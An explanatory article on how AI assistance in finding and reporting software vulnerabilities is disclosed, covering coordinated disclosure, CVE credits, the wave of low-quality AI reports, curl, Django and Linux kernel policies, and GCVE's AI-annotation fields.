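# Disclosing AI assistance in vulnerability reports and security research

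## How a vulnerability is reported, recorded and credited

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data, take control of a machine or make a service stop working. Many people who search for these flaws now use AI systems, mainly large language models that can read source code, run programs and write up the results. Disclosing AI assistance means stating that an AI system contributed to this work. A researcher can disclose it privately to whoever receives the report, publicly in the database entry for the flaw, or in a paper. Some people want the recipient to know, some want a label in the public record so that anyone can count AI-assisted findings, and others ask only for good evidence and would leave out whether AI was used.

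"Disclosure" is ambiguous here because security researchers already use it to mean revealing the vulnerability itself. "AI assistance" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that a model found the flaw, wrote the report about a flaw somebody else had found, or filled in the database entry afterwards. Different people usually do these jobs, for different readers, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to follow a single flaw from discovery to the public databases.

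### From the finder to the maintainer

Suppose a researcher (the "finder") discovers that a widely used open-source image library crashes on a malformed file, and that an attacker could craft the file to run code on a victim's computer. Posting the discovery online would help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone could install a fix. Finders therefore usually follow a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the people responsible for the software, they prepare a fix, and together they agree on a publication date. The period of silence between the private report and publication is called the embargo. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) is a long-standing handbook for the practice. In July 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined American, Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity bodies in issuing guidance for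 suppliers who want to set up a coordinated disclosure programme.

The report goes to a maintainer, a person responsible for the software who handles reports about it. In a large company, a product security team does the same job. A useful report names the affected version, explains the flaw and its likely impact, and includes a reproducer (also called a proof of concept), which is code or steps that trigger the flaw. The maintainer then triages the report, deciding whether it is real, new, serious and in scope. In open source, volunteers often do this work. At an online forum held in July 2026 by the CVE Program (2026), the body behind the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Stig Palmquist of the Perl software archive CPAN asked reporters for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce the issue. He said the length of AI-generated submissions can make legitimate findings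 harder to assess.

Some finders are also paid through a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people who report valid flaws. The person who approves the payment then becomes a second reader of the report. The Internet Bug Bounty, which the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) has run for open-source projects since 2013, paid only after a project's maintainers had acknowledged, triaged, fixed and published the flaw. The published notice had to include an identifier and a severity rating, and credit the claimant as finder. If several people had reported the same flaw, only the first was paid. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project received 20%.

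### The advisory, the identifier and the record

When the fix for the image library is ready, the project releases it with an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability and its fix. Administrators read the advisory to learn whether they run an affected version and what to install, and finders check it for their names. Syed (2026) points out in *Never Emitted* that public credit is the standard reward where no money changes hands. For a researcher without an institution, the public record is often the only lasting trace of the work that others can cite.

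By this time the flaw usually has an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE manages and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees. The identifier lets a vendor, a customer and a journalist be sure they mean the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the identifier and publishes the accompanying record. There were 543 CNAs in August 2026, including software companies, open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and bounty platforms. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic held temporary CNA status for flaws that their models discover in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* makes human validation a condition of the role.

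Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, has the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, directs another CNA to assign one. Once an identifier is public, the CNA that assigned it should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record is a structured entry that must name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, describe the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public source. The record must not be the first public disclosure of the flaw, so the advisory comes out before it or at the same time.

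Under these requirements, a CNA does not have to state who found the flaw or how. The prose description must not credit people, organisations or tools, so a CNA that wants to name the model behind a discovery has to use its own advisory or the optional fields for credit and source.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copies every CVE record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where its analysts have traditionally added severity scores, weakness categories and standard product names. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has done this only for priority cases and has simply listed the rest. According to Syed, most scanners (programs that check an organisation's machines for known flaws) and most downstream databases draw on the NVD's copy, so this version has the widest reach. Its users are security teams deciding what to patch first. Ray Carney of the security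 company Tenable told the July forum that these teams need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether it is reachable in their own environment. Syed thinks the origin of a finding is also useful for triage, since a flaw from a vendor's internal audit and one from an outsider have different histories, but origin clearly matters less to these teams than exploitation and reachability. It matters most to someone counting AI-discovered flaws, who seldom sees the private reports and has to rely on the public record.

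### The credits field and its roles

The record format that the CVE Program publishes has a field for acknowledging people, organisations or tools. Each entry holds a free-text name and, optionally, a role from a fixed list of nine:

- finder, who identifies the vulnerability
- reporter, who notifies the vendor or a CNA
- analyst, who validates the flaw or its severity
- coordinator, who facilitates the response
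- remediation developer, who prepares the fix
- remediation reviewer, who reviews it
- remediation verifier, who tests it
- sponsor, who supports the work
- tool, for "names of tools used in vulnerability discovery or identification"

So a CNA can already record, without any change to the format, that a model helped to find the flaw in the image library. But the role covers only the search, not the writing of the report or the drafting of the record. It also groups language models with fuzzers, which are conventional programs that feed software large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and only the free-text name distinguishes them. Because the name is free text, a CNA could instead enter a model under "finder", so a reader searching for AI discoveries would have to check both roles.

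The format also lets organisations add their own fields, as long as the names start with "x_". The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software in the Erlang language family, uses one to name the program that generated the record. Such a field would be a natural place to disclose AI used to fill in the entry. GCVE, a separate numbering scheme, already offers machine-readable tags for AI assistance.

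Credits also get lost as information passes from advisories to CVE records and then to the NVD. Syed looked at 238 CVE records from GitHub, which is a CNA as well as a code-hosting platform, and found that none carried credits, although every matching advisory named somebody. Across all CNAs, a little under half of the records from summer 2026 carried credits. The NVD drops these because its format has no field for them. Syed traced 43 records with credits into the NVD and found that none had kept them. For example, the CVE record for CVE-2024-56512, a flaw in Apache software, names Matt Gilman as finder, but the NVD's entry does not. A statement about AI in the credits field would also be lost.

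### Where AI enters the chain

AI can take part at every step, including the steps that happen on the recipient's side.

| Step | What an AI system can do | Who relies on the result | Where someone could state AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Review source code, generate test inputs | The finder, deciding whether to report | Private report, advisory, credits field, research paper |
| Reproducing and diagnosing | Write a reproducer, trace the cause | The maintainer, checking the claim | Private report |
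| Writing the report | Draft, translate or expand the text | The maintainer or bounty programme, in triage | Private report |
| Proposing a fix | Write a patch | The maintainer, reviewing code | Private report, a note with the patch, credits field |
| Publishing the record | Draft the description, suggest a weakness category or severity | Administrators, scanners, people who count records | Advisory, an extension field in the record |
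| Copying into databases | Match products, add context | Security teams, setting priorities | No credits field in the NVD |

In the first row, the model usually runs inside a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and workflow that let it search for flaws. Deana O'Meara of the chip maker NVIDIA told the forum that results depend heavily on the harness. A credit that names only the model therefore leaves out part of the tool.

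How often AI contributes to bug reports is hard to measure. In the largest attempt so far, *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They call a bug AI-discovered if an AI system identified it first, and a report AI-assisted if a person encountered the bug first and AI then helped to diagnose, reproduce or describe it. Language models sorted the reports, and human reviewers settled cases where two models disagreed. By this count, AI contributed to 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method could detect only AI use that left a trace in the public discussion. The sample also consists mostly of ordinary bugs and does not include security reports under embargo.

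The same study's results are a reason to ask which task the AI helped with. The odds that maintainers judged a report valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped with reproduction and 1.42 times as high when it had helped with diagnosis. Help with writing showed no such association. These associations may not be causal, since reporters who build a reproducer may simply be more careful, but the label "AI-assisted" alone combines uses that maintainers would want to distinguish.

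No one person knows all the ways AI was used. The finder knows how the search went but cannot know whether an analyst at the CNA later drafted the record with a model. Many analysts do, and participants in the forum reported using AI to draft CVE descriptions, add data to records, reproduce issues and translate. A bare "AI used" in a CVE record could therefore mean that AI helped find the flaw or that it helped write the record.

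### False reports, then real ones

Liu and colleagues recount that maintainers were warning as early as 2024 about reports that looked credible but were wrong and took real effort to refute. The pressure had grown by the end of 2025. According to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, low-quality reports over the holidays exceeded what the security team of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, could handle. The project began to require a minimum score for past accuracy on HackerOne, and from February 2026 newcomers without a score could no longer report through the platform. The data-transfer tool curl had closed its bug bounty in January.

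Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 that the first four months of the year had been full of "AI slop", but that the models had since begun to produce mostly valid reports. Liu and colleagues found a similar trend in their sample: among AI-involved reports that got a clear verdict, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. Volume also rose, and by August GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers, which Ficorilli believed to be a record for any CNA in a single year. Better models also made the remaining bad reports harder to spot. She said some are so convincing that a maintainer may find it easier to make the suggested change than to work out whether the flaw exists.

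The two problems overlapped more than this sequence suggests, as the closures of 2026 show. On 27 March, during Ficorilli's slop months, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty. It attributed the pause to an imbalance in a programme meant to pay for both discovery and repair, not to slop. AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Because of the pause, Node.js lost the funding for its own rewards, as the project explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. TYPO3, a content management system, ended its public bounty after using up the 2026 budget. Its security team also mentioned a growing number of AI-generated reports and repeated submissions of the same issues.

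On 1 October 2026, months after GitHub had seen report quality recover, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme because most of the reports it received were invalid. The programme began in August 2022, covers projects such as the Go language and Angular, and paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. The closure was less complete than the headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*), and earlier submissions are unaffected. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but not a reopening. An open channel that pays for reports may draw worse ones than a project's own inbox, which would explain why Google's experience differed so much from GitHub's.

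Google's statement blamed "automated submissions", but press coverage, including Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, described them as AI-generated. The inference is reasonable, but the submissions are private, so outsiders cannot check how many a language model found, how many it only wrote up, and how many came from older scanning tools.

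## The case for telling the person who receives the report

Maintainers who receive vulnerability reports, like outsiders, often have to guess whether a language model was involved. They get a finished text, perhaps with a reproducer, but nothing that shows how either was produced. People who favour disclosure to the recipient want the finder to explain this in a sentence or two of the private report. This is the least demanding form of disclosure, since it requires no database changes and nobody outside the conversation has to see it.

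### What a maintainer gains from knowing

Maintainers usually deal with security reports before other work, because a real one may affect every user of the software. A worthless report therefore disrupts their work more than a worthless feature request. In *The pressure*, an essay from May 2026, Daniel Stenberg described spending almost all his days on the reports sent to curl, which he founded and still leads. For each one, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code and draft an advisory.

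Maintainers used to be able to ration this effort partly by a report's appearance. A detailed, well-organised report had usually taken somebody real work, which was some evidence that the flaw existed. With language models, producing such a report takes nearly no work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the published AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and concluded that maintainers want disclosure so that they can adjust their expectations. They want to know which parts of a submission rest on the contributor's own understanding and which on a model's output. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a software toolkit from GitHub, say that without disclosure they find it harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

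AI-assisted reports tend to go wrong in particular places, so scrutiny can be fairly specific. In 2025 the security team of Django, a framework for building websites, was receiving reports with fictitious content, and warned reporters against citing Django features that do not exist. In 2026 kernel developers complained of speculative consequences, and of reports so long that the affected version was hard to find. By October 2026 Stenberg was complaining that models combined curl's options in sequences no real application would use. A maintainer who knows a model was involved can start by checking that the function exists, running the reproducer, and asking whether anyone would use the software that way in practice. These checks need updating as models improve, though so far AI-assisted reports have always had typical errors to check for.

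The argument also concerns who is responsible for the report. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, a database tool, hold the human contributor solely responsible and never accept "The AI generated it" as an answer. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, object to reviews in which they are in effect supervising somebody else's chatbot. This can happen when they question a reporter and receive pasted model output in reply.

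Taken alone, this argument for disclosure is weaker than it looks, because a project can hold people responsible for what they send without asking about AI. Disclosure helps more modestly, by showing the maintainer when to test whether a reporter understands the report and by putting the reporter on record, so that a false answer is a reason to refuse further submissions. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, do not penalize AI use in code contributions, but they reject contributions they suspect of undisclosed use.

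Disclosure also has drawbacks for the reporter. Yang and colleagues mention the extra work of documenting tool use and contributors' worry that maintainers will treat marked submissions differently. Many projects try to reassure contributors by saying they do not want to police tools.

### The questions that curl and Django put to reporters

On 6 May 2025 Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw in curl through HackerOne would have to answer a new question: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" (Willison, 2025). Anyone who answered yes could expect a stream of follow-up questions to establish that a person had understood the report. Stenberg also began banning people as soon as the team judged their reports to be slop. He likened the volume of these reports to a denial-of-service attack and said curl had yet to see a single valid security report made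 with AI help.

Six days later, Stenberg (2025), in *AI guidelines*, asked curl's mailing list for help writing a policy. The resulting rule came out on 15 May and, as The New Stack quoted it, required anyone who had asked an AI tool to find problems in curl to say so in the report. In August, a participant on the mailing list of musl, a library for C programs, cited curl's requirement while the project was discussing its own AI rules (Openwall, 2025). Musl's draft warned contributors that an AI tool's confabulations would burden maintainers more than a foreign language would.

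curl's form and its written rule did not cover the same thing. The form combined finding the flaw with generating the submission, and a single yes served for both. The written rule applied only to finding. Someone who discovered a flaw by hand and then had a model tidy the English would have had to answer yes on the form, yet had nothing to reveal under the rule. A maintainer who saw the yes could not tell this careful person from someone who had pasted in a chatbot's first guess, except by asking the follow-up questions.

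Under the policy that Willison (2025) quoted in July, Django's security team required reporters who used AI to name the tools and say what they used each one for, such as analysis, writing the description or writing the exploit. Reporters also had to verify that the vulnerability was real and reproducible, and to leave out fabricated code and placeholder text. The team would close reports without responding if they looked like unverified AI output, and could ban reporters who repeatedly made poor submissions.

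This is the better question because the answer affects what the maintainer should check. If a model wrote the exploit, the maintainer should run it before reading further, but if a model wrote only the description, the finding may be sound even if the prose is unreliable. Django's version also requires reporters to verify AI output as well as disclose it, so disclosure doesn't give them permission to send unchecked output. It takes longer to answer, though, and a reporter who used three tools over a weekend may not remember exactly what each one did. It is also hard to know how finely anyone can divide up such work.

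### How many projects ask

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) made the largest count of these rules in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, found AI policies in 245, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation. They classified all 281 by hand. Two of them independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of judgements.

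Of the 281 policies, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use. Another 131 (46.6%) give no guidance on disclosure, and 13 (4.6%) state that contributors need not disclose. The requirement is very recent. In a separate set of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, projects created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

Projects agree much less on what a disclosure should contain. Of the 122 content requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 33% for the name of the tool, 13% for the extent of use and 7% for the model version. Some projects forbid what others request. Apache Kafka's maintainers want a line in the commit message (the note that accompanies a code change) crediting the AI tool, while those of Requests, a popular Python library, make contributors delete such lines. The Linux kernel's developers recently stopped requiring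 model names in commit messages because they did not want to advertise proprietary software. That objection also applies to Django's approach, though less strongly, because few people see a private report.

The 48.8% is a share of the policies, and the researchers found no AI policy for most of the popular repositories. The 137 that require disclosure are under 7% of all 2,036 projects and organisations examined. Nearly all the policies cover code contributions, but only 88 (31.3%) address AI use in issues, bug reports or security. Of those, 44 permit it, 41 forbid it and 3 encourage it. When policies specify where to disclose AI use, it is usually in the description of a proposed code change or in the commit message. Only six specify the description of an issue, the nearest equivalent to a vulnerability report.

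The survey of the 2,000 repositories covered dedicated AI policies, contribution guides and instruction files for coding agents, but not separate security policies, which is where Django's team put its rule. It therefore shows that requiring disclosure from people who submit code has become normal, but not how many projects require it from people who report vulnerabilities.

Yang and colleagues looked at fewer projects in more depth, and did include security policies. They started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, kept the 37 projects with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. Because they selected projects for having rules, their counts are no guide to how common such rules are. Their aim was to identify the reasoning behind each policy as it stood in February 2026, and they sorted the projects into three groups:

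- 40 accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure, verification and human responsibility.
- 14 refuse it outright, often because its copyright status is unclear.
- 13 apply their ordinary quality standards and have few rules specific to AI.

llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers, belongs to the first group. Its maintainers require explicit disclosure of all AI use, and they also refuse any security report without a working reproducer. The disclosure tells them what they are dealing with, and the reproducer decides whether they deal with it at all.

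Yang and colleagues placed curl in the third group based on its contribution guide, which applies licensing and quality obligations whether or not the contributor used AI. The classification fits the direction curl was already moving in, though it looks odd at first for the project with the best-known disclosure question in the field. Yang and colleagues also found the boundary between the first and third groups the hardest to draw.

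### What happened at curl

The question did not stop the bad reports. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and it stayed low enough after May that Stenberg kept adding measures. Some of the bad reports were not obviously AI-generated, but he suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent them and that they had hidden its use better. In December, posting as bagder, he announced another line on the submission page, telling reporters to be brief and not to let an AI write hundreds of lines for them.

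curl closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. The programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019, and Stenberg considered it a success until the second half of 2024. He now thought the money was encouraging people to invent problems. The team moved its reports to GitHub at the same time and regretted it within weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again* that the project was returning to HackerOne on 1 March, without rewards. The shortcomings he listed included that the team could not publish invalid reports on GitHub or label the slop for its own statistics.

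After the return, the quality of reports recovered, and Stenberg (2026) declared the slop era over in *High-Quality Chaos*, a post of 22 April. According to daily.dev's summary, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of confirmed reports was back at around 15 to 16% and the volume had doubled. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. Few readers of the May 2025 announcement would have predicted that the confirmed share would recover while AI use became almost universal.

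The disclosure question probably didn't cause this improvement. It was already in place during the worst months, and the improvement came only after curl removed the bounty and the models got better. When Stenberg polled other maintainers, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django reported the same trend. These projects had no common disclosure rule, so better models are the more likely cause. Stenberg's remark that he had never seen a valid AI-assisted report also soon became outdated. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI scanning tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

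Maintainers still have to read the reports, even when the reports are better. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years. The maintainers had stopped taking vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. In a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* that the project had received hundreds of reports over the last few months, all involving AI to some extent. He called the new problem "high volume, high quality" and considered it much harder than the old one.

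Asking whether a reporter used AI becomes less useful when almost every report is AI-assisted. Let *p* be the share of AI-assisted reports that are valid and *q* the share of all other reports that are valid. Before reading the answer, a maintainer can estimate the chance that a report is valid only as the average of *p* and *q*, weighted by how many reports of each kind arrive. After reading it, the maintainer can use *p* or *q* instead. The answer is therefore useful only if *p* and *q* differ and both kinds of report arrive in reasonable numbers. In May 2025, by Stenberg's account, *p* at curl was zero, so a yes was a strong warning. By October 2026, all the reports were AI-assisted, so a yes only confirmed what he already assumed.

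Stenberg's "every single one" is his own judgement, though, based on the language, length and detail of the reports. Those are signs that a model wrote the text, but they are much less reliable for telling whether a model found the flaw, which is what curl's written rule of 2025 was about.

curl seems to have lost interest in the declaration. The vulnerability disclosure policy that curl had on its website in early November 2026 contains no duty to state AI use. Reporters should explain the issue briefly in their own human voice, and should not paste in long AI-generated explanations. The policy does not settle whether the HackerOne form still includes the 2025 question, and Stenberg's October post on AI-made reports does not mention it. The question would matter less now in any case. Since 26 October curl has told people to submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub,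 and over the last few years more than 90% of submissions could quickly be assessed as below high severity. Most reporters should no longer need the HackerOne form.

Django's more detailed question is more useful when everybody uses a tool, because tools differ. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models scan important open-source projects. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities (11%), judged 36 to be ordinary bugs (80%), dismissed 3 as not even bugs, and found 1 completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports from all sources had been ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the scanner produces good findings but labels far too many of them as vulnerabilities.

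That is useful to know before opening the next report from the same source, and the maintainers could learn it only because they knew where the batch came from. One batch of 45 is weak evidence, and curl had just become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which would lower the confirmed share for any source. Still, recipients who know which tool was used can build up a record of how it tends to be wrong, which they can't do if the report discloses only "AI used: yes".

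### The Linux kernel's rule: an AI-found bug is public

The Linux kernel's developers found a use for this information that does not depend on the quality of the report. A person who finds a security bug in the kernel normally writes privately to the maintainers of the affected part, with a copy to a private security list where the team is small. Once a fix is ready, the developers can hold it back for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, so companies can prepare their updates. Since May 2026, the procedure has been different for bugs found with AI.

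The change began on 3 May, when Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed text telling people who use AI to keep reports short, write in plain text, stick to verifiable effects, and test both the reproducer and the fix. Three days later Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and still leads its development, replied that he wanted to go further. In his view, a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not a secret, so the private list has no reason to handle it.

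Willy Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". He had found bugs with such tools himself and knew that skill in directing them mattered a lot and luck mattered even more. A reporter who had worked hard with a model might be the only person to have found the bug. But the security team had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and Tarreau observed that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. He wanted to allow for rare exceptions but said he did not know how to phrase them.

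Under the final text of *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting them, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think nobody else knows about it. The stated reason is that several researchers find these bugs at around the same time, often on the same day. Torvalds highlighted the change in mid-May when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1. In the announcement, reproduced in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, he described people spending all their time forwarding duplicates or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. Reporters cannot see one another's messages on a private list, so they have no way to avoid sending duplicates.

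Reproducers are the exception to this openness. The reporter must make sure the AI tool provides one and test it thoroughly, and if it does not work, maintainers should seriously doubt the report. But in the public message, the reporter must mention only that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can then ask for it in private. This keeps the code that triggers the bug private for as long as possible, even though anyone can read that the kernel has a bug in a certain function.

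By September the developers had added duties for the AI assistants themselves. An assistant must read the instructions and the kernel's threat model, verify that the bug is real, write a fix, and draft a plain-text report that gives the affected version, the problem, the conditions and the status of the reproducer. It must also list the recipients, but the instructions are not quite consistent about who they are. The fix goes to the maintainers and the public list, and the report and reproducer go only to the maintainers, yet another passage is written as if the report will be public.

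Joshua Peisach raised the main objection in the same discussion (Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). He accepted that anyone could in theory find such a bug, but said that this has always been true of open-source code and that someone still has to look. He argued that announcing a bug before a fix exists draws the attention of people who were not looking. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that its discoverers published with its own website when it had neither a patch nor a CVE identifier. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs.

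Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, had sided with Torvalds. He had seen so many duplicates over the previous two months that he no longer thought the private list should handle these bugs. He also argued that companies outside the project can see what their models produce, so a finding is never entirely private.

Peisach is right that a bug can be findable without having been found, but the duplicates are evidence that these bugs are being found. If three people report the same bug within two days, at least three people know about it, and any attackers who found it would not have reported it. The kernel developers have published no count of how often this happens, and "systematically" is their own summary of experience on the list. That is enough to show that secrecy protects many of these bugs less than it used to, but not that it protects none of them. Withholding the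 reproducer is a partial concession to that point. In October, curl's maintainers accepted a similar risk for less serious flaws. Stenberg conceded that public handling gives attackers a slightly longer window. curl chooses which flaws to handle publicly by severity rather than by AI use.

The kernel project's reasoning is the best argument for telling the recipient. How a bug was found is a clue to how many other people found it at about the same time with the same model, and the maintainer needs that clue to decide whether an embargo is worth keeping. A working reproducer proves that the bug exists but doesn't show how many others have found it, so disclosure is useful even when every report is accurate.

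The rule also applies only to AI that identified the bug, so a reporter who found a flaw by hand and used a model to write it up can still report it privately. But the instructions don't require reporters to declare AI use in the report, so the developers depend on them to choose the right channel. Someone who wants an embargo, or who believes, as most do, that their finding was exceptional, has a reason not to mention the model.

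## The case for a label in the published record

When a reporter tells Django's security team which AI tools found a flaw, only a handful of people learn it. The CVE record later gives other users of the software the affected versions and a description, but usually nothing about the tools. Supporters of a label want the tools named in the CVE record or the advisory, ideally in machine-readable form. Anyone could then count AI-assisted findings, people who know the case could dispute a wrong label, and readers could decide how far to trust the entry.

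Some advocates of a label want it to show which flaws AI found, while others care more about which parts of a record AI wrote. There seems to be only one published standard, and it serves the second group.

### What readers could do with a label

Google published 194 CVE records for its Chrome browser in all of 2025, and 378 between January and mid-May 2026. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, suspected that AI discovery tools had caused the increase, probably a combination of Anthropic's Mythos and Google's own models, but he had no confirmation of which tools Google had used (Cyber Daily, 2026). He may well be right. A change in how Google divides flaws among records could also raise the count, however, and a label on each record would let him check his explanation.

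Counting is a little easier when credits name the AI company. VulnCheck listed 40 CVE records attributed to Anthropic, 28 for Firefox. Ten of the others came from a project called the Month of AI-Discovered Bugs, which credits its work to "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". A person can see that this names a security firm, a model and the model's maker, but a program that looks for an exact name would miss it. VulnCheck warns that its attributions are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent because CNAs fill in credits differently.

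Credits are easy to count when records use consistent names. GCVE's public database has a page for each credited contributor, and its *XBOW* page lists three records that credit XBOW, an AI system for security testing. But the page looks the same as one for a person, so readers have to know already that XBOW is an AI system.

Another reason for labels is that AI-generated data can be wrong. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who works on GCVE at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, thinks AI can speed up triage but may also invent details, overstate severity or introduce systematic bias. He argues that people who use AI-generated data need to know where it came from, which model produced it, whether a human reviewed it, and which part of the record it affects (Dulaunoy, 2026, *GCVE*).

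The risk of systematic bias is a particularly good reason to publish the label. A maintainer who doubts a private report can question the reporter, but a company whose scanner imports thousands of severity ratings has nobody to ask. If a model turns out to overrate one type of flaw, labels would let the company find and recheck every rating that model produced.

Some security vendors also want to use AI discovery to decide what to fix first. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* argues that AI attribution should be more than an "interesting metadata field". One of its examples is CVE-2026-42945, a flaw in the web server nginx for which 37 distinct public exploits appeared in just over a week. For several other AI-discovered flaws, including three in Windows, an exploit appeared within one to eight days. This is weak evidence that AI-discovered flaws are more urgent,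 because Securin chose examples that already had exploits and did not compare them with similar flaws found by people. A consistent label would make that comparison possible.

Rapid7, another vendor, wants AI-discovered findings to come with guidance on whether an attacker can reach the flaw. It also wants records to include metadata on how flaws can be chained together. A guidance requirement that applies only to AI-discovered findings can work only if someone labels them.

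### The fields of GCVE BCP-05-X-01

GCVE needs labels more than the CVE Program does because it has less central control. Its numbering authorities, called GNAs, assign their own identifiers and publish records without central approval, and readers choose which GNAs to trust. CIRCL, which operates GCVE, announced it in April 2025. On 17 May 2026, GCVE (2026) added the first extension to its record format, BCP-05-X-01, where "BCP" stands for best current practice. The extension is optional but recommended.

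Version 1.2 of the standard, which GCVE (2026) published on 14 June, lets a GNA attach one or more annotations to a record. The `scope` field shows whether an annotation covers the whole record or a single field, such as the description or the references. The GNA must name the field in `field_name` if the annotation covers only one, and must otherwise leave `field_name` out.

The `ai_level` field grades the involvement:

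- none: nobody used AI or automated processing
- assisted: AI or automation helped a human analyst, who remained the main author or decision-maker
- augmented: AI or automation materially enriched, transformed, classified or summarised the information
- generated: AI produced the content with little or no human-written input

The `review_status` field records human checking as none, partial or full. Keeping it separate from `ai_level` is sensible because a fully generated description that an analyst has checked line by line may be more reliable than a lightly assisted one that nobody has reread.

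The `models` field lists the models used. Each entry can give the model's name, version, provider, identifier and web address, and whether it ran locally or through a particular service. The `tags` field holds standard terms for the type of processing, such as summarisation or classification, and the `description` field explains the processing in plain language.

The `gna_source` field holds the number of the GNA responsible for the annotation. A GNA can put a different number beside a model, which overrides the general one for that model. This matters when one organisation publishes an annotation about a model that another organisation ran. According to GCVE (2026), the June revision clarified these rules so that readers can distinguish between content provided by the authority that assigned the identifier, additions by another GNA, and enrichment by an external system.

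What else a GNA has to fill in depends on the level:

| Field | If `ai_level` is none | If `ai_level` is assisted, augmented or generated |
|---|---|---|
| `review_status` | Forbidden | Recommended |
| `models` | Forbidden | Recommended if the model is known |
| `tags` | Optional | Recommended |
| `description` | Optional | Recommended |
| `gna_source` | Optional | Recommended if the source is known |

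Imagine that a GNA publishes a record for the image-library flaw from the first section. An analyst had a model condense the maintainer's long advisory into the record's description, then checked the result. With an invented GNA number and model, the annotation could look like this:

```json
{
  "ai_level": "augmented",
  "review_status": "full",
  "scope": "field",
  "field_name": "description",
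  "description": "A model condensed the maintainer's advisory. An analyst checked it.",
  "tags": ["ai-computer-assisted:summarization"],
  "gna_source": 9999,
  "models": [
    { "name": "example-model", "version": "2.1", "source": "local" }
  ]
}
```

A program can read from this annotation that AI affected only the description and that a person reviewed all of it. The annotation also identifies the model, in case the description turns out to be wrong. Software that does not support the extension can ignore the annotation and use the rest of the record as before.

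The levels are harder to apply than they look. The definition of "augmented" mentions summarising, so the example uses that level. But one of the standard's own examples gives the level "assisted" to a summary that a language model wrote and an analyst reviewed, and another gives "augmented" to a summary that was only partially reviewed. Two GNAs could reasonably grade the same work differently, so `review_status` and `models` are probably more dependable than the level.

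The levels also cover any kind of automation. A GNA that used a simple script to tidy product names could not truthfully choose "none", even if no language model was used on the record. Anyone counting the use of language models must also check the model names.

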